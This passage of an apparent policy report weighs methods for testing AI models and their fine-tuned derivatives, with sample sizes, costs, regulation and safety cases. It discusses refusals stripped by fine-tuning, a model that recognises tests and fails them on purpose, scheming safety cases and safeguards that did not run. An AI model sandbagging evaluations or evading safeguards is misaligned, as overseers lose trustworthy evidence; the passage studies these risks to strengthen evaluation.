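n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

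where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. For a rise from 32% to 40%, close to the average effect Wang and colleagues found, the bracket is 0.2176 + 0.2400 = 0.4576. Multiplying by 7.85 and dividing by 0.08² gives about 560 prompts.

| Change from parent to derivative | Prompts per model |
|---|---|
| 26% to 66% (dangerous knowledge restored after unlearning) | about 20 |
| 1.6% to 4.8% (the safer medical derivative of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) | about 470 |
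| 32% to 40% | about 560 |
| 32% to 35% | about 3,900 |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | about 23,500 |

Testing both models on the same prompts can reduce these numbers, because both often answer the same prompts harmfully. Let *b* be the share of prompts that only the derivative answers harmfully and *c* the share that only the parent does. The bracket in the formula then becomes *b* + *c* − (*p*₂ − *p*₁)². If *b* is 14% and *c* is 6%, the rise is still 8 points, but detecting it takes only about 240 prompts.

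Other considerations increase the number of prompts needed. A screen with an 80% chance of detecting an 8-point rise would miss one in five derivatives with that rise. Reaching the 95% power that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend would take about 930 prompts without pairing. A screen with four separate tests, each at the 5% level, would raise a false alarm for up to 19% of unchanged derivatives. Keeping the overall rate near 5% takes about 800 prompts per test, although an evaluator may prefer the extra alarms if a full evaluation is cheap. Prompts written from the same template provide less information than independent ones, so more are needed.

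A modified model can pass even if its behavior has changed. If both models score 32% on 560 different prompts each, the 95% interval for the difference is about ±5.5 percentage points. Whoever modified the model should report that interval.

A short screen can therefore cover common and easily provoked problems: a large loss of refusals, excessive refusal, a collapse in general ability, or the return of knowledge that the developer tried to remove. It can't cover rare harms. With 560 prompts, a parent that fails 0.1% of the time will produce about one harmful answer in every two runs, and a derivative that fails twice as often will produce about one per run. Even if both models answered the same prompts and the derivative repeated every one of its parent's failures, detecting the doubling would take about 7,800 prompts.

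The screen also misses abilities that appear only in long agent tasks, misbehaviour that depends on the situation, and effects on what novices can do in a laboratory. If the case for releasing the parent depended on evidence about one of these, passing the screen doesn't show that the evidence still applies to the derivative. The derivative's maker has to repeat the relevant test or rely on the original developer's results for the worst modified copy it tested.

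### Thousands of derivatives

There are too many derivatives to do all this by hand. In 2026, Han and Takahashi counted about 2,700 tagged derivatives of just four models with 1 to 2 billion parameters on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. A keyword filter reduced these to about 1,300. The count excludes private copies and untagged derivatives.

Kapoor and colleagues' agent benchmarks cost about $4,400 per model in computing, so testing 2,700 derivatives would cost about $11.9 million. The $4,400 figure comes from large commercial models, so it overstates the cost for these four small ones and is a better guide to the cost of testing derivatives of a strong open-weight model. If a screen costs $20 and 30% of derivatives fail it, screening all 2,700 and fully testing the 810 failures would cost about $3.6 million. Most of that would pay for the full evaluations, so the saving depends on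 how many derivatives fail the screen.

An evaluator could save more by testing a random sample. A hundred full evaluations would cost $440,000. If 20 of the 100 derivatives proved less safe, the share in the whole population would probably be between 12% and 28%. This estimate would help a regulator who wants to know how common the problem is, but it wouldn't show whether a particular untested derivative is safe. If none of the 100 had a severe fault, up to 3% of the population, or about 80 derivatives, might still have one. These estimates require a random sample. Han and Takahashi chose models that were well documented and varied, including some that their makers had made unsafe on purpose, so their results can't show what share of all derivatives is unsafe.

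A shared test suite makes results comparable and lets evaluators reuse the same questions for every derivative. Han and Takahashi's suite contains 12,538 prompts from 15 public benchmarks. Running all of it on 2,700 derivatives would produce about 34 million answers, and having three AI judges mark each one, as they did, would take about 100 million judgements. A screen of 560 harmful requests would produce about 1.5 million answers. Modifiers can train on public questions, so some of the suite's questions should be private.

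The third option is to have each modifier test its own derivative. This spreads the cost of testing across thousands of modifiers, so each pays a small share, and each knows its training data and intended use better than anyone. But a modifier also has a reason to report good results and may not know how to run the test.

The best arrangement probably combines all three. Each modifier would run a standard screen and publish the raw answers, and an outside body would retest the most-downloaded derivatives and a random sample of the rest. If 10% of modifiers misreport their results, a random check of 50 derivatives has a 99.5% chance of including at least one of theirs. Hacker and Holweg also propose a public database of models and modifications, which would give the outside body a list to sample from.

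### Who can retest and who must

| Party | Access | Money | Legal duty to retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer updating its own model | Full | Usually enough | Continuous assessment in the EU for systemic-risk models; its own criterion in California and New York |
| Developer whose customers fine-tune a closed model | Full | Usually enough | Depends on who counts as the modifier |
| Developer of an open-weight original | Only to copies that others publish | Usually enough | No clear duty to test each outside copy |
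| Outside modifier of an open-weight model | Full | Often little | In the EU, mainly above the compute threshold for systemic-risk models; usually none under the state laws |
| Company that puts the derivative in a product | Varies | Varies | EU rules on high-risk systems, for some uses |
| Outside evaluator | Published copies, or by agreement | Limited | None |

When customers fine-tune a closed model through the developer's service, the developer should run the screen, because it holds the parameters and can block a model that fails. The law is less definite, since the European Commission decides case by case who the modifier is, but it suggests that control over the parameters may be an important factor.

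Whoever modifies an open-weight model has the access needed to evaluate the result, but usually falls below every legal threshold that would require it. The EU's rules on high-risk systems will cover some of the companies that build products on modified models, but not yet. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels research centre CERRE, reports that lawmakers have postponed compliance to late 2027 or 2028, and that the EU's AI Office is still writing guidelines on substantial modification.

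Liability may give modifiers a stronger reason to test. Hacker and Holweg argue that a company that substantially modifies a model becomes its "manufacturer" under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive and may have to pay for harm from defects. They propose that the original developer test the base model on standard benchmarks and that the modifier test the adapted model in its intended setting. If the developer keeps the base version, either party can later rerun a harmful request on both versions to see whether the fault came from the base model or the modification.

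That division of work depends on what the original developer publishes. A modifier who wants to run the screen needs:

- the exact parent model, still available after newer versions replace it;
- the test questions, with the parent's answer to each;
- the temperature, the instructions and the version of the judge;
- the results for modified copies tested before release, including the worst one;
- the compute used in training, without which a modifier in the EU may have to use the lower fallback threshold.

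Current rules provide only part of this. The European Commission's list of documentation for companies building on a model includes the model's intended tasks, technical specifications and training data, but not its test results. Those go in a separate file that the authorities can request. Most open-source developers are exempt from both kinds of documentation unless their model is in the systemic-risk class. California requires large developers to publish summaries of their test results, but these are too brief for comparing two models question by question.

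The model cards that developers publish voluntarily often leave out safety information that someone modifying a model needs. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* covers the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. Of these, 498 have a model card and 376 have fields about safety, but the safety sections often consist of general disclaimers, without a test procedure or observed failures. Developers also rarely disclose which other models they used to train their own, so someone modifying a model can't tell where the original model's refusals came from.

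Developers have good reason to keep some questions secret, because a detailed set of questions about making a virus could itself be dangerous. They could publish the ordinary harmful requests and give the dangerous questions to a trusted outside body, which would run them on any derivative submitted to it and return only the scores.

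## Comparing the methods for two example releases

Suppose a developer has finished a frontier model called Alder and is considering two ways to release it. In the hosted release, people outside the company can use Alder only through the developer's interface, with its filters on, and cannot fine-tune it. In the open release, anyone can download the parameters. Alder and the scores below are invented, but most of the other figures come from real studies.

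The developer wants to support the same claim for either release: for a year, untrained people with Alder will complete the core laboratory work of making a virus at most twice as often as those with only the internet. The developer assumes an attacker can spend up to $50,000 on computing. It has four weeks and $400,000 for testing. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* suggests that thorough, timely evaluation of new capabilities might cost millions of dollars a year, so $400,000 is plausible for one claim about one model.

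### Five methods on eight criteria

The table rates each method for the hosted release, and the first four rows include a score out of 5. These scores apply to one claim about one release, whereas Clymer and colleagues rated kinds of safety argument in general.

| Criterion | Benchmark | Agent tasks at several budgets | Red teaming | Uplift trial | Modified copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of evidence | 1/5: frontier models beat experts (about 61% against 21.6%), so a reassuring score is unlikely | 3/5: a failure counts only up to the tested budget, and 8% of hacking tasks needed over 10 million tokens | 4/5: a skilled team's failure was worth 3.2 bits in an invented example | 4/5: measures the outcome itself, but a trial with 153 people could not exclude a doubling | 3/5: fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of 65 versions of one small model |
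| Validity | 2/5: no novice takes part | 3/5: plasmid design tests revealed errors that later hindered novices | 4/5: attackers use the real product, but do no laboratory work | 5/5: novices do the work, and a control group does it without AI | 2/5: customers will never have these copies |
| Coverage | 4/5: hundreds of questions on many topics | 2/5: few tasks, each long (71 in one hacking suite) | 3/5: attackers can follow up surprises, but English-only attacks miss failures (0% unsafe answers in English, 9.3% in five other languages) | 1/5: three laboratory tasks, with materials supplied | 4/5: one copy can stand in for many untried prompts |
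| Scalability | 5/5: hours per model, though 29 of 60 benchmarks were highly saturated | 4/5: $800 for eight benchmarks, but $9,500 for PaperBench | 2/5: 800 expert hours per model in an invented example | 1/5: $1.9 million and more than a year | 3/5: one study ran 360 trials per model |
| Learning curve | Nearly flat on medical questions (+0.3 points) | Steep: a 2-hour time horizon at 2.5 million tokens, 14 hours at 50 million | No published rate | Slow: with two trials a year, the eighth starts after three and a half years | Steep: one training step restored over 25 points for six of eight unlearning methods |
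| Ability to find known faults | No figure | No figure | Rarely measured, though an automated auditor succeeded in 35.5% of audits through chat alone | No figure | Fine-tuning recovered a hidden coding skill when other techniques did not |
| Access required | A customer's | A contained version that does not refuse | The finished product | One fixed version for months | The parameters, or a developer willing to do the training |
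| Survival under modification | Poor after unlearning: one score rose from 24% to 71% | Poor: on some tasks, 50 examples raised accuracy sharply | Very poor: fine-tuning cut refusals from 100% to about 1% | Good only if participants use a copy without refusals | Good, up to the testers' own budget |

For agent tasks, the lower price is the median Ndzomga found for one agent on eight benchmarks, and the higher price is Hugging Face's estimate for one full run of PaperBench, including grading.

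### Removing methods that cannot support the claim

The developer should first remove any method that fails a condition the claim requires. There are three here:

1. The method can produce a result within four weeks and $400,000.
2. It tests what attackers will have, including anything they can turn it into.
3. A reassuring result is clearly more likely if the claim is true than if it is false.

The uplift trial fails the first condition. Hong and colleagues needed 39 four-hour sessions. At two sessions a day, these would fill 20 working days, the whole four weeks, leaving no time to recruit people or analyse results. Holding sessions more often also would not make the cells grow faster. Moving the trial to a computer would not necessarily help, since the ten participants from non-science backgrounds in Zhang and colleagues' study did their tasks over two months.

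The benchmark fails the third condition because Alder will probably beat the experts on virology questions whether or not it can help a novice in a laboratory. OpenAI's o3 had already beaten them by the time Hong and colleagues' trial found no clear benefit from AI. A benchmark is still worth a few hours' work to check that a modified copy remains competent.

For the hosted release, red teaming, agent tasks on the original Alder and tests on modified copies all meet the three conditions, so the developer can weigh all three methods. For the open release, red teaming fails the second condition because anyone can remove the refusals that the red team attacked, and agent tasks on the original Alder fail it for the same reason. That leaves only tests on modified copies, though the developer can still use the agent tasks to measure what each modified copy can do.

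A budget condition is reliable only if the cost figures behind it are accurate. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026), which treats the choice of a software agent as a decision under a budget, describes a 50-task run with a published cost of $489.29 and a reconstructed cost of $41.76. The published figure was 11.7 times the reconstructed one because of errors in accounting for cached text, which providers usually charge less to process again. An error of that size could lead a developer to reject a test it can afford.

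The developer sets the deadline. It can run the uplift trial after a hosted release, but it should postpone an open release if only a trial would settle the question.

### How the weights decide the winner

Evaluators often combine scores by multiplying each by a weight and adding the results. The next table shows the totals for the hosted release under three sets of weights. The percentages in each heading are the weights for strength, validity, coverage and scalability, in that order.

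| Method | Evidence matters most (40, 40, 10, 10) | Coverage matters most (10, 10, 60, 20) | Cheap repetition matters most (10, 10, 20, 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 2.1 | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| Agent tasks | 3.0 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| Red teaming | 3.7 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Uplift trial | 3.8 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Modified copies | 2.7 | 3.5 | 3.1 |

Without the conditions, the first set of weights would put the uplift trial first, which the developer can't finish in time, and the other two would put the benchmark first, which can't support the claim. A weighted total can rank an unsuitable method first because a high score on one criterion can make up for a disqualifying weakness on another.

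Among the three methods that pass, red teaming ranks first under the first set of weights, modified copies under the second, and agent tasks under the third. All three sets are defensible, so a developer that chose its weights after seeing the scores could justify whichever of these methods it preferred. The scores are also rough, and the step from 1 to 2 may not be worth as much as the step from 4 to 5.

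Weighted totals are more useful when the differences are large. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the safety policies of twelve developers on 65 weighted criteria. A company that adopted every leading practice among its peers would score 54%, three times the current median. A threefold gap would probably remain under most reasonable changes to the weights, but the gap between 3.7 and 3.8 in the first column would not. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) reviews 16 ways of measuring AI progress and concludes that none provides a single number that could replace the rest.

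The developer can make the trade-off more directly by asking how the claim could be false and which method would reveal it. The hosted release depends mainly on its safeguards, so the most likely failure is that somebody gets past them. Red teaming tests this directly and should come first. Agent tasks come second because they show how much help such a person would get. Testing a modified copy comes third, to check for skills that Alder hides or that ordinary prompting doesn't bring out.

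| Method | Hosted release | Open release |
|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | First | Removed: users can delete the refusals |
| Agent tasks | Second | Used only to measure the copies |
| Modified copies | Third | First, and the only main evidence |
| Uplift trial | After release | Before release, if the developer postpones it |
| Benchmark | Check on the copy's competence | Check on the copies' competence |

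For the hosted release, two red teams of ten experts working 80 hours each would cost $240,000 at an assumed $150 an hour. If the teams work separately, their results count as two trials. Running 100 agent tasks five times each at $20 an attempt would cost $10,000. McFadyen and colleagues point out that both ends of the capability curve are useful, because the low end indicates what people with little money could do and the high end indicates what well-funded groups could do. The token limit should be high, since AISI found that the latest models were still improving at 100 million tokens or more. The developer could spend $70,000 on testing a modified copy and keep $80,000 to retest the version it releases.

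For the open release, the developer should spend nearly all its budget on making and testing modified copies of Alder. But it can no longer assume that attackers have only $50,000, because a richer group could modify Alder and publish the result. If that group might spend $1 million, the developer can't match it with $400,000, and no method meets the conditions. The developer then needs a larger budget or a narrower claim, such as one limited to copies that cost less than $50,000 to make.

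### Two tests with the same weakness

Suppose the developer runs two tests of whether Alder can guide a novice, and Alder does badly on both. On each test, 80% of acceptable models do badly, and so do 20% of dangerous models, even though they have the ability. Doing badly on one test therefore lowers the probability that Alder is dangerous from 50% to 20%.

If the tests are independent, a dangerous model passes both 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2) and an acceptable one 64% of the time. If a model passes both, the probability that it is dangerous falls to about 6%. Independence is a reasonable assumption if the tests go wrong for unrelated reasons. For example, the first might be an agent task that sometimes ends too early, and the second a test on a fine-tuned copy that sometimes has too few training examples.

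Now suppose both tests put ordinary prompts to the same unmodified model. A dangerous model recognises that it is being tested 10% of the time, and then does badly on purpose in both tests. In the other 90% of cases, each test misses it one time in nine, for unrelated reasons. Each test still misses 20% of dangerous models (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9), so on its own it looks exactly as good as before. But the chance that both miss is now

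0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)² = 0.11

or nearly three times the 4% for independent tests.

| Reassuring results | Chance if the model is dangerous | Chance if it is acceptable | Probability of danger afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Two independent tests | 4% | 64% | 6% |
| Two tests that the model may recognise | 11% | 64% | 15% |
| One of these and a weaker, independent test | 6% | 64% | 9% |

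The second test adds 2 bits of evidence if it is independent of the first, but only about half a bit if it isn't. However many tests of the same kind were added, a dangerous model would still pass all of them at least 10% of the time. Reliability engineers call the share of failures with a common cause the beta factor, and *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) applies it to AI systems that check one another. Here the beta factor is one half, because recognition accounts for 10 percentage points of the dangerous model's 20% pass rate. The same paper calculates that if reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, no number of reviewers is worth more than two independent ones.

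The last row of the table replaces the second test with one that misses 30% of dangerous models. Although this test is weaker, it is the better addition because its misses are unrelated to those of the first test. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) similarly argues that researchers should often prefer a less reliable safety technique if it fails for different reasons from the rest. For Alder, this favours using a fine-tuned copy for the second test, because training that rewards good performance should make deliberate failure less likely.

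Evaluators can estimate the overlap by running both tests on models with a planted, hidden skill and counting how often both miss it. Among 100 such models, they should expect both tests to miss the skill in about four if the tests are independent and in about 11 if they share this weakness. Ten models would be too few to reliably tell these two cases apart.

The same problem affects reviews of published research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI agent that writes ten papers, each with evidence that its successor is not scheming. A reader who treats the papers as independent will be too confident, even if every paper is correct. Costa measured the concentration of sources in a real collection of 71 quantitative results about AI progress and found that 52 came from one METR programme. The collection has 16 sources, but 1 divided by the sum of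 their squared shares of the results is 1.85, so it is as concentrated as if it had fewer than two equal sources.

### Combining the results in a safety case

A safety case is a suitable place to combine these results because the developer has to write down what each one supports and what it assumes. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, list four components: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. For the hosted release, the objective is the claim about novices, and the scope is one version of Alder, with its filters on, for one year. The argument has two branches:

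- The safeguards stop untrained people from getting substantial help. The evidence is that both red teams failed.
- Anyone who gets past the safeguards still can't get enough help from Alder. The evidence comes from the agent tasks and the modified copy.

Either branch would be enough if it were certain. The open release has only the second branch, which in that case must hold for every copy an attacker could make or download.

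Writing the argument out also reveals assumptions that no test has checked. The first branch depends on the filters running on all traffic, which is easy to get wrong. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on its contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. A red team that attacked the public product in those months could have tested the filters thoroughly without learning that contractors' chats were unfiltered.

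Buhl and colleagues argue that this kind of explicit reasoning helps developers and outsiders find weaknesses in a risk assessment, and that it leaves developers free to choose suitable tests. They concede that little empirical evidence shows safety cases work, although people who use them in other industries mostly think they do. Their example also includes an expiry condition, which allows for a year of better prompting and scaffolding, and for further training with roughly 10% of the original compute, after which the developer must write a new case. This condition may work for a hosted model, but for an open model it has the same weakness as other compute triggers.

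### What critics found in 2026

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed criticism of a real safety case. Google DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. It said that a model would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to do so, and that tests showed Gemini lacked these abilities. Six reviewers spent about four person-months on the safety case. They praised its clear structure, but found that it did not define "severe harm", and they could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on the release.

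Barrett and colleagues judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini did badly on those particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use. The stealth tests were less independent than their number suggested, and nothing ruled out that Gemini had failed on purpose. The reviewers also objected to arguments that treat either of two branches as enough, because adequate confidence often requires both. This objection also applies to the hosted Alder, so its developer should try to make both branches strong.

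Their counterexamples are less convincing. To show that severe harm doesn't require stealth, they cite the CrowdStrike software update that crashed 8.5 million computers in 2024 and a faulty program that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012. The Knight Capital loss falls below their own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both cases were also accidents, while Google DeepMind's argument was about models that scheme. The CrowdStrike case does show that ordinary oversight can miss a single disastrous change, which weakens the assumption that only an exceptionally stealthy model could get one through.

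The reviewers considered expressing the strength of the evidence as likelihood ratios, but decided against publishing numbers because the inputs were too subjective and the tests overlapped. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) similarly notes that one doubt about an argument can make another more likely, and leaves the method for combining such doubts to later work. The percentages for Alder are therefore useful for comparing plans, but a developer shouldn't present a figure like 6% as the measured risk of a real model.

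*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises the whole approach. In industries such as aerospace and nuclear power, engineers begin a safety case when they start designing a system and maintain the case until the system is retired. AI developers mostly write theirs at the end, to justify a release. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout development, and that testing is only one step in the argument. A safety case written at the end can become "paper safety", a document that serves to justify a decision someone has already made.

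Other critics want to do without safety cases. Feakins and colleagues discuss Greenblatt, who argues that writing them is bad for developers' thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case does collect evidence about risks, from the start of development. This is a good answer in principle, but it doesn't show that companies rushing to release a model will write such cases. Feakins and colleagues are also a little too critical of the earlier literature. Buhl and colleagues had noted that some industries begin a case before development and update it throughout, though they said little about how AI developers could do this.

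The criticism matters more for the open release because the developer can't correct the model afterwards. Most of the safety case for an open model therefore has to rest on decisions made before and during training, such as which biological data to leave out. Four weeks of testing at the end come too late to change those decisions.
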